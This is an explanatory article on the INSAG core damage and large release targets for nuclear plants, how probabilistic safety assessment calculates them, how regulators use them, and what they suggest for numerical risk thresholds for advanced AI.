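# The INSAG safety targets for nuclear plants as a model for numerical risk thresholds in AI

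## What the INSAG targets say and how a core damage frequency is calculated

The INSAG safety targets are numerical goals for how rarely a nuclear power plant should have a severe accident. They come from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), a panel of senior experts from industry, research, education and regulation. It advises the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that issues nuclear safety standards. INSAG published the targets in 1988, two years after the Chernobyl accident, and revised them in 1999. Severe core damage should occur less than about once in 10,000 years of operation at an existing plant, and no more than once in 100,000 years at a future one. People who want numerical limits on the risks of advanced AI have since pointed to nuclear power as a field that already uses them.

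A reactor core holds uranium fuel in sealed metal tubes. Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds, but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long afterwards. If nothing carries the heat away, the tubes fail and the fuel can melt, which is called severe core damage. This doesn't necessarily harm anyone outside the plant, because most plants also have a containment, a strong and nearly leak-tight structure around the reactor. Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania suffered severe core damage in 1979, and nobody off the site needed protective measures. A large release happens when much of the radioactive material also escapes the containment. There are therefore two numbers to set, a core damage frequency (CDF) and a large release frequency (LRF).

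The INSAG targets count events per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year, so the chance of an accident grows with the number of reactors and how long they run. A plant that just meets 10⁻⁴ a year (one in 10,000) has about a 0.4% chance of severe core damage over 40 years. *IAEA Safety Targets and Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Hirsch, Einfalt and colleagues, 1989), a critical study for Greenpeace, applied the same figure to all the power reactors due to be running in 1990 and got about one such accident worldwide every 20 years. INSAG's own illustration, in the IAEA's *The Safety of Nuclear Power* (1992), uses the stricter target for future plants. With 1,000 such plants, an accident like Three Mile Island would happen on average once every 100 years, and one that calls for protecting people off the site once every 1,000 years.

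### The wording of 1988 and 1999

The later text is paragraph 27 of the IAEA's *Basic Safety Principles for Nuclear Power Plants* (1999), usually cited as INSAG-12. It revises a 1988 report of the same name, INSAG-3. Both reports are mostly about how to design, run and supervise a plant, and only a small part of each deals with numerical targets.

| | INSAG-3 (1988) | INSAG-12 (1999) |
|---|---|---|
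| Severe core damage, existing plants | below about 10⁻⁴ a year | below about 10⁻⁴ a year |
| Severe core damage, future plants | ten times lower | not more than 10⁻⁵ a year |
| Large off-site releases, existing plants | accident measures *should* make them at least ten times rarer | accident measures *could* make them at least ten times rarer |
| Large off-site releases, future plants | a further factor of ten | "practical elimination" of large early releases |

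The core damage figures stayed the same, but the release figures changed in two ways. In 1988 INSAG said that managing and mitigating severe accidents *should* cut large releases by a factor of ten, which gives 10⁻⁵ a year for existing plants. In 1999 it wrote *could*. That reads more like a remark about what is feasible than a demand, so anyone who quotes 10⁻⁵ as INSAG's current limit on releases is relying on the 1988 text.

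The other change concerns future plants. INSAG-12 asks for the practical elimination of accident sequences that could lead to large early releases, "early" meaning before people nearby can be protected. People often give INSAG's target for large releases from new plants as 10⁻⁶ a year, which is the core damage target of 10⁻⁵ divided by ten, but that figure is not in INSAG-12. INSAG did imply it in 1992 by speaking of one accident per millennium among 1,000 plants, which is one per million reactor-years. *Whither Safety* (2009), a chapter from a reactor safety course, notes that the number is missing from INSAG-12 and treats it as probably equivalent to practical elimination.

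Practical elimination is similar to meeting a frequency target of 10⁻⁶, but not the same. It means designing a plant so that a type of accident is physically impossible or, with high confidence, extremely unlikely. A designer can make an accident impossible by removing its mechanism, without calculating a frequency. Claiming that an accident is extremely unlikely requires strong evidence as well as a low frequency. A calculated frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with a huge margin of error would be below 10⁻⁶ but would not justify "high confidence".

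The phrase "practical elimination" was fairly new when INSAG adopted it. According to the reference article *Practical Elimination*, it first appeared in 1993, in safety objectives for future pressurized water reactors. Two years later, a group of experts convened by the IAEA proposed stricter aims for new designs in *Development of safety principles for the design of future nuclear power plants* (1995). They wanted designers to address severe accidents explicitly, and suggested eliminating whatever could make the containment fail early, so that people nearby would not need to evacuate quickly. The IAEA's current design standard also uses the phrase, but applies it to releases that are early *or* large, a wider class than INSAG's "large early" releases. The IAEA now has a separate guide to the subject, *Design Extension Conditions and the Concept of Practical Elimination*.

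There has never been a single definition of a "large" release. Hirsch and colleagues complained that INSAG had not explained the term in 1988, and had to assume that it meant accidents in which the containment fails early. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) surveyed current practice in more than twenty national organisations and still found no uniform definition. Some countries define the term by a quantity, such as 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, and others by a consequence, such as having to relocate the public for a long time. Several regulators, including those of Canada, China and Hungary, have written 10⁻⁶ a year for new plants into their own criteria, so the figure's authority comes from national regulators.

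INSAG's reports are advice. *Safety principles for nuclear power plants*, a 1989 article in the IAEA's bulletin, explains that INSAG-3 was not an IAEA safety standard because the agency had not asked its member states for comments before publishing it. This set it apart from the codes that the agency's Board of Governors had adopted. INSAG-12, a report by the same advisory group, has no more force. Even the IAEA's standards bind a plant only where a country adopts them, because each state is fully responsible for the safety of its own facilities.

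The nuclear community still took the advice seriously. The agency received more than 56 sets of comments on INSAG-3 from 25 countries. Most were favourable, although some respondents doubted that countries with established nuclear programmes had much use for the document. In the IAEA's *Application of the Principle of Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (2024), INSAG still refers to the 1999 text.

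### From component failures to a core damage frequency

A core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ is too low to check by observing one plant. Even the world's commercial water-cooled reactors had run for a combined total of only about 5,000 reactor-years when INSAG reviewed the record in 1992. Engineers therefore calculate the frequency from the ways a plant can fail, using probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which is called probabilistic risk assessment in the United States. Analysts first applied PSA to nuclear plants on a large scale in the 1970s, and INSAG reviewed its strengths and limits in the IAEA's *Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (1992).

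The analyst starts by listing initiating events, which are upsets that make the safety systems act, such as a pipe break or the loss of the plant's connection to the grid. The analyst then assigns each event a frequency per year. The list has to be as complete as possible, because the total leaves out the contribution of any event that nobody thought of.

For each initiating event the analyst then draws an event tree. It branches at every safety system that ought to respond, one branch for the system working and one for it failing. A path from the start of the tree to the end of a branch is an accident sequence. Some sequences end with the fuel safely cooled and others with a damaged core. The frequency of a sequence is the frequency of the initiating event multiplied by the probability of each branch along the way:

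frequency of sequence = f × p₁ × p₂ × …

where f is how often the initiating event happens and each p is the chance that a given system fails, given what has already gone wrong. That last condition is easy to skip over, and a lot hangs on it.

The branch probabilities come from fault trees, which work in the opposite direction. The analyst starts with the failure of one system and traces it back through every combination of component failures that could cause it. A pump stops if either its motor or its power supply fails, so those probabilities roughly add. A system that needs only one of its two pumps stops if both fail, so the pumps' failure probabilities multiply.

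The basic inputs to the fault trees are failure rates for individual valves, pumps, relays and human actions. The best source for these rates is the plant's own history, but a single plant produces few failures, and one that hasn't been built has none. Hirsch and colleagues estimate that a plant must run for more than ten years before its data are usable. Analysts therefore fill in with generic data from similar equipment elsewhere. INSAG urged them to combine plant and generic data by Bayesian methods, which start with a general estimate and gradually correct it with local observations. Human error is harder to quantify because, although analysts can estimate how often an operator forgets a step, the wrong actions an operator might take are, as INSAG put it, "almost unlimited" in number.

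Finally, the analyst adds up the frequencies of all the sequences that end in core damage, over all the initiating events, to get the core damage frequency. According to INSAG's review of the method, most assessments of proven designs gave values between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. INSAG thought it reasonable to leave out families of events rarer than about 10⁻⁷, but warned that if a plant's total was well below 10⁻⁵, a large enough number of omitted events could start to matter.

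The calculation breaks an accident into the separate failures it requires. An accident that happens once in 100,000 years is too rare to observe, but each of those failures may be common enough to measure, and the product of the measured numbers can be very small. INSAG acknowledged that the result is a degree of belief, based partly on data and partly on judgement, and that the share of judgement grows as the probability shrinks.

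### Two diesel generators

A single accident sequence shows how the multiplication works and where it can go wrong. The figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular plant.

Suppose that a plant loses outside power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years. Two diesel generators stand ready to run the cooling pumps, and either can do the job alone. Each fails 3% of the time when the plant needs it. If both fail, the staff still have a few hours, and there is a 10% chance that they do not restore power before the core overheats. If the diesels fail independently of each other, then:

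0.05 × 0.03 × 0.03 × 0.1 = 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ a year

That frequency is about once in 220,000 reactor-years, a little under half of the 10⁻⁵ that INSAG allows a new plant for all sequences together. The inputs can be estimated from modest amounts of data. For example, a few hundred test starts would show whether a diesel generator fails 3% of the time.

Multiplying 0.03 by 0.03 assumes that one diesel failing doesn't make the other more likely to fail. This is seldom true of identical machines, which may share a batch of bad fuel, a design flaw, or a technician who makes the same mistake on both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

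Say that 5% of each diesel's failures are of this kind and take out both machines. The chance of losing both to a shared cause is 0.05 × 0.03 = 0.0015. The remaining 95% of failures are still independent and add 0.0285 × 0.0285, or about 0.0008. Together that makes 0.0023, where the simple calculation had 0.0009, and the sequence now comes to:

0.05 × 0.0023 × 0.1 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year

The frequency of this one sequence is now higher than the whole target for a new plant, even though each diesel still fails 3% of the time.

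Adding a third diesel of the same type helps much less if a shared cause can disable all three. If all failures were independent, the third diesel would reduce the frequency of the sequence to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, more than thirty times lower. With the shared cause, the frequency only falls to about 7.6 × 10⁻⁶. A backup of a different make, in another building and with its own fuel, would do more. INSAG reached the same conclusion in 1992 and called for more diversity in safety systems.

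The 5% is very hard to estimate. Several redundant systems very rarely fail together, so analysts mostly extrapolate from single failures, often with no clear causal link between these and the multiple failure they are trying to predict. INSAG believed that in many cases this leads them to overestimate common-cause failures. Hirsch and colleagues, by contrast, argued that analysts leave out so many dependencies that published core damage frequencies are probably too low for this reason alone. They added that different teams studying the same system can get results that differ by several orders of magnitude. The scarcity of data, which INSAG itself described, makes it hard to say who was right. In the example, the sequence's frequency exceeds 10⁻⁵ only if the shared fraction is above about 4%, and no plant will have enough double failures to tell 4% from 5%.

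The problem is worse for a design with few independent barriers, because there are fewer probabilities to multiply. INSAG's example was Chernobyl before 1986, where a fault in just the system that controlled the chain reaction could destroy every barrier. Any calculated probability of disaster there would have depended almost entirely on a guess about human error or a common-cause failure of that system.

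### Beyond core damage

A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. A Level 2 assessment also analyzes how the containment would withstand the heat and pressure of a damaged core, and estimates how much radioactive material would escape and how often. The large release frequency comes from this step. A Level 3 assessment traces the material through the environment to its effects on health.

INSAG's factor of ten applies to Level 2. *Whither Safety* points out that it amounts to requiring the containment to fail in fewer than one in ten core damage accidents. With the diesels, 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ core damage accidents a year would then lead to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ large releases a year. The plant may not achieve that factor, because the equipment that cools the containment may need the same electricity that was lost.

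The error margins widen from level to level. For proven designs, INSAG estimated that the 90% range of a Level 1 result spans roughly a factor of ten, and that of a Level 2 result up to several orders of magnitude. A plant with a central estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ might then have a range from 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, so it would meet a target of 10⁻⁴ on the central estimate but not at the top of the range. Hirsch and colleagues pointed out that the 1988 target came with no instruction on which value to use, and that hardly any assessment of the time would have shown the target met with 99% confidence. INSAG later recommended using confidence levels, such as the 95th percentile, with technical limits of this sort.

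The result also depends on which events an assessment covers. Many assessments at the time covered only faults inside the plant and left out external events such as earthquakes and floods. Hirsch and colleagues counted 38 American assessments up to January 1989, of which 14 gave a core damage frequency above 10⁻⁴ from internal events alone. Of the 16 that also included external events, 10 gave a frequency above 10⁻⁴. Most assessments also covered only a reactor running at full power, although some safety systems may be out for maintenance during a shutdown.

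The IAEA's 1995 proposals conclude that any document with a numerical target should also give guidance on what the calculation must cover and how confident the analyst must be in the result. Paragraph 27 of INSAG-12, published four years later, specifies neither, so two countries can both adopt a target of 10⁻⁴ and still hold their plants to quite different standards.

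## How the numbers were derived and how regulators use them

INSAG-12 states its targets without explaining where they come from. Judging by the dates and matching numbers, they are probably based on two decades of earlier British and American work on how safe a reactor should be. The American work is well documented, especially in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* (2025), a history written for the expert committee that advises the agency.

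### Where 10⁻⁴ came from

In 1967 F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed judging reactors by a curve that showed how often an accident could acceptably happen, given how much radioactive iodine it would release. Larger releases had to be rarer. Until then, American regulators had checked plants against hypothetical accidents and never put a number on the risk that remained. INSAG's targets are a simple version of Farmer's idea, with two points instead of a curve.

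Two years later the American engineer Chauncey Starr compared the benefits and death rates of activities people already accept, such as driving, flying and hunting. He concluded that people accept about a thousand times more risk from things they choose to do than from things others impose on them. People living near a reactor have usually not chosen it, so by this reasoning the reactor has to be much safer than a car. In 1981 Starr, by then at an electricity industry research institute, turned this reasoning into numbers. According to the NRC history, he suggested an upper bound of about 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, similar to the risks of everyday life, and a design target of a hundredth of the smallest risk from natural hazards.

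Comparing a reactor with such figures requires a way to calculate accident frequencies. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, provided one for light-water reactors, the most common type. It estimated that a core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ a year. The later target of 10⁻⁴ is twice that frequency, so on Rasmussen's estimate existing plants already met it.

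The Three Mile Island accident prompted official work on a safety goal. In October 1980 the NRC's advisory committee proposed a goal of less than 10⁻⁴ a year for large-scale fuel melting. It did not rely on a lower figure because, with earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures to consider, it would be hard to show with high confidence that a plant did much better. The committee therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted.

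Industry groups also arrived at 10⁻⁴, but by different reasoning. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, wanted to limit accidents as serious as Three Mile Island to one every several decades across all the reactors it expected to see. General Atomics, a reactor company, linked 10⁻⁴ to the projected lifetime of the whole American nuclear programme. None of these arguments is based on a calculation of harm to the public.

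The NRC proposed the same core melt figure in 1982 and kept it in a trial policy from 1983, but left it out of the final policy of August 1986. That policy instead has two health objectives, which limit the added risk of death that a plant may impose on people nearby:

- For an average person living within a mile of the plant, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying soon afterwards, compared with the risk of death from all other accidents.
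- For people living within 10 miles, the plant should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying of cancer.

The trial policy had averaged the cancer risk over everyone within 50 miles. The smaller radius is stricter because it leaves out people farther away, who would receive little radiation and lower the average. The 0.1% figure is the Commission's judgement of a risk low enough that people near a plant would have no special concern. The Commission added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant.

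The 1986 policy also suggested that large releases should happen less than once in a million reactor-years. In 1973, regulatory staff had already proposed that frequency for a serious accident. The NRC tried for years to define a "large release". In 1993 its staff concluded that any definition would make the guideline several orders of magnitude stricter than the health objectives, and the Commission let them stop. The agency came to rely on a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year and a large *early* release frequency of 10⁻⁵. These are surrogate targets, which limit intermediate events that are easier to estimate than deaths. They were chosen so that a plant that meets them also meets the health objectives.

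### The arithmetic from deaths to core damage

An appendix to the NRC's *Feasibility Study for a Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Regulatory Structure* (2007) works through the calculation. It starts with early deaths. The average American's risk of dying in an accident, such as a car crash, is about 5 × 10⁻⁴ a year. The health objective allows a plant to add 0.1% of that:

0.001 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 5 × 10⁻⁷ a year

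The next step requires the chance that someone living within a mile dies soon after a large early release. The appendix uses 0.03, the highest value that an earlier NRC study found for accidents starting inside the Surry plant in Virginia. It assumes a large hole in the containment and a release before people nearby have effectively evacuated. If such releases happen at the target frequency of 10⁻⁵, the added risk is:

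10⁻⁵ × 0.03 = 3 × 10⁻⁷ a year

This is 60% of the limit.

For cancer, the background risk of death is about 1 in 500 a year, or 2 × 10⁻³, so the plant may add 2 × 10⁻⁶. The appendix puts the chance that a person within 10 miles later dies of cancer at 0.004, a deliberately pessimistic value from a very uncertain range. It also assumes that the containment is open, so that every core damage accident leads to a large release. At the target core damage frequency of 10⁻⁴, the added risk is:

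10⁻⁴ × 0.004 = 4 × 10⁻⁷ a year

This is a fifth of the limit.

Working backwards from the health objectives shows how far the targets could be relaxed. Large early releases could happen 1.7 times as often as the target before the plant exceeded the limit on early deaths. Core damage could happen five times as often as its target, or once in 2,000 reactor-years, before the plant exceeded the limit on cancer. If the containment prevented a significant release in nine accidents out of ten, the cancer limit would allow core damage once in 200 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors could then damage a core every two years and still meet both health objectives, provided that nearly all the releases came after people had left. The health objectives therefore don't explain why the core damage target is as low as 10⁻⁴. The earlier arguments about investment, public confidence and what engineers could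 demonstrate explain it better.

The margin for early deaths is much smaller. Two reactors on one site, each just meeting the release target, would together add 6 × 10⁻⁷ a year to a nearby resident's risk of early death, which is over the limit. The usual American practice is to assess each reactor separately, which avoids this result. The NRC feasibility study proposed adding up the risk from all new reactors on a site, and noted that this would be a major change.

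The American health objectives require comparing reactor risks, which are calculated with a model, with risks measured by counting deaths, such as the risk of dying in a car crash. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *The Structure and Application of High Level Safety Goals* (2011), a review by a group of national regulators, warns against assuming that calculated reactor risks are accurate enough to compare with road accident data.

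The objectives also cover only deaths. NRC staff pointed out in 1997 that Chernobyl had shown that land contamination is a major social harm, but the agency has never set a goal for it. It considered the question again after the Fukushima accident and decided in 2013 only to update its cost-benefit guidance.

### What INSAG could have known

This derivation can't be the source of INSAG's figures, because INSAG-3 came out in 1988, before the Surry results (1990) and the appendix (2007). The appendix's stated purpose is to show that 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ are acceptable surrogates, so it is a check on numbers already in use.

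A likelier source is a letter that the NRC's advisory committee wrote in May 1987. The committee recommended a core melt frequency below 10⁻⁴ "for all but a few existing plants", and less than one chance in ten of a large release if the core melts. INSAG published the same pair of numbers a year later. It may have found the 10⁻⁴ figure elsewhere, though, since that figure had been common in American proposals since 1980.

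The basis of the stricter figure for future plants is less clear. By 1990 the American industry was aiming for 10⁻⁵ in new designs, and its utilities described this as a goal for protecting their investment. Core damage can ruin a plant's owner even if nobody outside the plant is hurt, so owners have reason to want a lower frequency than the health objectives require. The NRC praised the industry's goal but refused to make it a requirement. INSAG may have had the same reason for asking future plants to do ten times better, but this is a guess.

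### How national targets differ

For new light-water reactors there is fairly broad agreement. The Nuclear Energy Agency found in 2011 that most countries applied a core damage frequency of 10⁻⁵ and a large release frequency of 10⁻⁶. Targets for existing plants vary more, as the newer survey by Gordon and colleagues shows. These are some of its entries:

| | Core damage, existing plants | Core damage, new plants | Releases, existing plants |
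|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 10⁻⁴, objective | no separate figure | 10⁻⁵ (large early), objective |
| Hungary | 10⁻⁴, limit | 10⁻⁵, limit | 10⁻⁵ (large or early), limit |
| Switzerland | 10⁻⁴, limit; 10⁻⁵, objective | none listed | 10⁻⁶ (large early), objective |
| Finland | 10⁻⁵, objective | 10⁻⁵, limit | 5 × 10⁻⁷ (100 terabecquerels of caesium-137), objective |
| Netherlands | 10⁻⁶, limit | 10⁻⁶, limit | none listed |

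An existing plant with a core damage frequency of 5 × 10⁻⁵ would meet the American objective but exceed the Dutch limit by a factor of fifty. The regulators of Belgium, Germany, Spain and Sweden set no numerical criteria, although Swedish operators must choose and justify their own. Britain's numerical targets apply to radiation doses and deaths, not core damage.

### A limit, a goal and a screen

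The same number can do quite different work depending on what happens when a plant meets it or misses it.

When the number is used as a limit, a plant must meet it to operate or get a licence. American regulators have mostly avoided this. In 1990 the NRC said that the results of safety assessments were still too uncertain to serve as licensing standards. Its staff later drafted rules for advanced reactors, known as Part 53, that would have made applicants show for the first time that they met the health objectives. The commissioners rejected this and preferred to let applicants propose their own measure of risk, according to White (2024) in *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation*. White's organisation, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, had campaigned against the requirement, partly because it would effectively have forced every applicant to produce a detailed probabilistic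 assessment. In July 2026 Gordon and colleagues reported that the NRC had since adopted a licensing approach for all reactor types that uses estimates of harm to the public. The 1986 policy on safety goals was still unchanged when the agency published its history in August 2025.

Britain uses its numbers more as goals. The regulator has a "basic safety level" of 10⁻⁴ and a "basic safety objective" of 10⁻⁶ for the yearly risk that accidents at a site kill a person living outside it. A new facility should at least meet the basic safety level. Even then, British law requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), so the operator has to keep making improvements until it can show that the money, time and effort for the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the gain in safety.

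*A Proposed Hierarchical Safety Goal Framework for Japan* (Zheng, Narukawa and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the legal duty continues even below the objective. Gordon, who works for the British regulator, and colleagues add that the regulator generally won't spend its own resources seeking further improvements there. Both accounts can be true, but an operator below 10⁻⁶ will feel much less pressure than the law suggests.

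The United States also uses its numbers to screen new requirements. Under the backfit rule, the NRC can order changes to an existing plant without regard to cost if the plant needs them for "adequate protection" of the public or to comply with existing requirements. For other changes, the agency must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the benefit justifies the cost. Staff usually first estimate how far the change would lower the core damage frequency. A reduction of 10⁻⁴ or more clearly counts as substantial. For smaller reductions, the decision also depends on how likely the containment is to fail early.

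A plant that already meets the 10⁻⁴ target can't reduce its core damage frequency by another 10⁻⁴, so no improvement there passes the screen automatically. At the two-diesel plant in the earlier example, adding a third diesel of a different make could remove at most the 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ a year that comes from that accident sequence, about an eighth of the 10⁻⁴ reduction that counts as clearly substantial. The US regulator would have to justify ordering the new diesel, whereas in Britain the operator would have to justify leaving it out.

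The American approach responds to a problem from the early 1980s when, according to Zheng and colleagues, the NRC imposed many costly changes with little clear benefit, and some did harm. For example, it required such frequent cold-start tests of emergency diesels that the tests wore them out. Using the safety goal as a screen prevents some of this, but it also makes it hard for regulators to ask for more once a plant meets the goal.

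### Japan and the target that plants already meet

Japan has used 10⁻⁴ as an objective for core damage frequency and is still discussing whether to adopt formal safety goals. Its operators now calculate frequencies of roughly 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ for their plants. Zheng and colleagues argue that a target of 10⁻⁴ would therefore give operators no incentive to improve. They fear it would revive what Japanese critics call the "safety myth", the pre-Fukushima belief that a plant is safe if it complies with the rules.

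A much stricter target would cause a different problem, which they call the "curse of 10⁻⁶". If a plant's future depends on getting a result below 10⁻⁶, its analysts have a reason to choose favourable assumptions, and may do so without noticing. The assessment then stops being useful for finding weaknesses. The Japanese regulator is poorly placed to catch such assumptions, because it mostly gives general comments on operators' assessments and does not verify them independently.

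The paper proposes separating the limit from the goal. In the first layer, the regulator sets fixed upper limits on harm. The paper gives Japan's interim figures as examples: 10⁻⁶ a year for an individual's risk of early death or death from cancer, and the same frequency for a release of more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137. The caesium limit covers land contamination, which the American health objectives leave out.

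In the second layer, each operator must set its own target for core damage or releases below the plant's current estimate. A plant with an estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ might aim for 10⁻⁵. Every ten years the operator would update the estimate, choose a new target below it and commit to physical improvements. The regulator would review the plans and the model. France already has a ten-year review of this kind, which compares old plants with the standards for new ones and has led to major changes in equipment.

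This deals with the incentive problem better than a single number does, but it creates new ways to game the system. An operator whose target depends on its own starting estimate benefits from making that estimate pessimistic, because it can later meet the target by refining the model. The demand for physical improvements makes this harder, but the regulator would still have to work out how much of each reduction came from new equipment and how much from new assumptions. According to the paper, Japan has too few specialists to do that well. The proposal also does not make clear when an operator may stop reducing risk. The paper appeals to ALARP, but a rule that every new target must be lower than the last estimate includes no test of gross disproportion. A plant already near 10⁻⁶ could spend heavily to remove small risks in its model while larger risks that the model omits remain.

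## Proposals for numerical risk thresholds for AI

The INSAG targets limit how often an accident may happen, whereas most of the thresholds that AI companies use limit what a model can do before it needs more safeguards. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), by Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that companies and regulators should also state how much risk is too much. When the OECD asked the public that year for useful reading on AI thresholds, respondents named this paper more often than any other, according to *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025).

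### Compute, capability and risk

A compute threshold applies to the amount of computation used to train a model, which is easy to check but a poor guide to danger. A capability threshold applies to what the model can do, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. A risk threshold applies to the likelihood and severity of harm. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not increase by more than Y percentage points the chance that cybercriminals cause X amount of damage.

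They leave X and Y open, and the values are hard to set even for cybercrime, which already has real cases. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month. The paper nevertheless proposes a set of measurable indicators instead of a single definitive threshold.

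A developer could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the risk of releasing a model and releasing it only if the estimate is below the threshold. It could also use the threshold indirectly, by working out which capabilities would push the risk over it and setting capability thresholds at those levels. Koessler and colleagues mainly recommend the indirect use for now, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. They think regulators should eventually set the risk thresholds.

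Proponents of risk thresholds give several arguments for them. A threshold is defined in terms of harm, which is what the public cares about, rather than a test score. It lets developers compare different dangers, such as cyberattacks and pandemics, and spend their safety budgets where they reduce risk the most. A company that sets a limit in advance will find it harder to justify a release to itself later. Developers can also switch to better safeguards, because the limit doesn't prescribe particular ones. Regulators in nuclear power, aviation and shipping already use limits of this kind.

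The argument that a fixed limit stops companies from talking themselves into a release is weaker than it looks, because a company that can't move the limit can still adjust its risk estimate. This is the "curse of 10⁻⁶" that worries Japanese nuclear specialists.

Setting a threshold requires deciding how far benefits can offset harms, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how cautious to be when the estimates are uncertain. In nuclear safety, the British ALARP duty addresses cost, and INSAG's advice to use a high percentile of the estimate addresses uncertainty. The nuclear targets are less helpful on benefits, because they apply to a plant however useful its electricity is.

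Experts are lukewarm about numerical thresholds. Schuett and colleagues surveyed 166 experts in late 2024, mostly from an OECD network, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that thresholds should be at least partly quantitative scored 0.62, with almost a third of respondents neutral. A single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67. Respondents from outside industry tended to agree that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds (0.70), while those from companies, which would have to follow this indirect route, were neutral (−0.08).

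### Capability as a surrogate for harm

American regulators use core damage frequency as a surrogate for deaths. A capability threshold could serve as a similar surrogate for AI risk, since a developer can test what a model does more easily than it can predict an attack.

An invented example shows what this would involve. Suppose a government decides that a new model may add at most 10⁻⁴ a year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill more than 1,000 people. Five groups a year would try to use the model for such an attack. A group succeeds 0.1% of the time without the model and 2% of the time with its full help. With no safeguards, the model adds:

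5 × (0.02 − 0.001) = 0.095 attacks a year

That is about one every ten years. To get down to 10⁻⁴, the safeguards would have to stop all but one in 950 attempts to get this help.

INSAG required a reactor's last barriers to prevent a large release in only nine out of ten core damage accidents, because core damage was already rare. An AI model with a dangerous capability has it all the time, so there is no rare first event to lower the overall probability of harm, and the safeguards have to provide nearly all of the reduction.

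The same limit also sets the capability threshold for a model with no safeguards. The model may add at most 10⁻⁴ attacks a year across the five groups, so it can raise each group's chance of success by only 0.002 percentage points, from 0.1% to 0.102%. An experiment would need tens of millions of volunteers to detect that difference. To stay within the limit, a developer would have to add safeguards long before its tests showed a clear effect.

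*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without a calculation. It recommends that developers leave a margin of safety. For example, developers who plan to let anyone download a model could set the threshold halfway to the ability of a human expert. The paper also suggests checking whether the top of the range of estimates, not just the average, is below the limit. It offers no definitive likelihoods and asks for "good, not perfect" thresholds. This advice is sensible given how little data there is, but it does not settle how large the margin should be.

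### Stuart Russell's numbers

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a standard AI textbook, explained his proposed figures in Damian Whitworth's December 2025 interview *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. He said that if an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown is one in ten million a year, an acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

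His figure for a meltdown, one in ten million (10⁻⁷), is much stricter than INSAG's targets for severe core damage, which are 10⁻⁴ at existing plants and 10⁻⁵ at future ones. It does match the limit on large releases in Russia and France, as listed in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, an online collection of safety limits from many industries. However, a meltdown that stays inside the containment is not a large release. Russell has also used other figures. At a Munich conference he gave one in a million for a meltdown, according to Koch in *Germansplaining*.

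Correcting the premise changes Russell's result by a factor of 100. If extinction must be 10 to 100 times rarer than core damage at a new plant, the limit is between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ a year. Russell also has an argument that doesn't depend on reactors. In pre-trial testimony on 2 December 2025, quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, he said that the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids and similar hazards, and put the acceptable level closer to one in 100 million a year. This is a better basis for a threshold because both risks being compared are risks of extinction.

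Either limit is far below the risk that many people in the field estimate. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of about 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, dismisses all such figures as wild guesses and thinks catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some estimates refer to extinction and others to the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control.

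Estimates of AI risk usually don't cover a single year. Russell told Whitworth that AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous". Dividing a 10% risk by his yearly limits gives 10 million to 100 million. Spreading the 10% over a century gives about 0.1% a year, which matches the ratio he stated. He may have had some such period in mind, but the interview doesn't mention one. In Munich he said that the risk was too high by a factor of 10 million, which is the result of comparing a total risk of 10% with a yearly limit.

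The gap remains even at low estimates of the risk. A one in 10,000 chance of extinction from AI this century is about 10⁻⁶ a year, which is still 100 times Russell's looser limit.

### Per model, per developer or worldwide

*Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk* shows how much the units vary between industries. These are some of its entries:

| Event | Limit or target | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage, INSAG | 10⁻⁵ | reactor-year |
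| Large release, Russia and France | 10⁻⁷ | reactor-year |
| Sudden, widespread failure of a US hospital building | 10⁻⁷ | building, per year |
| Catastrophic failure of a US airliner | 10⁻⁹ | flight-hour |
| Harm to the public from a US space launch | 10⁻⁴ | launch |

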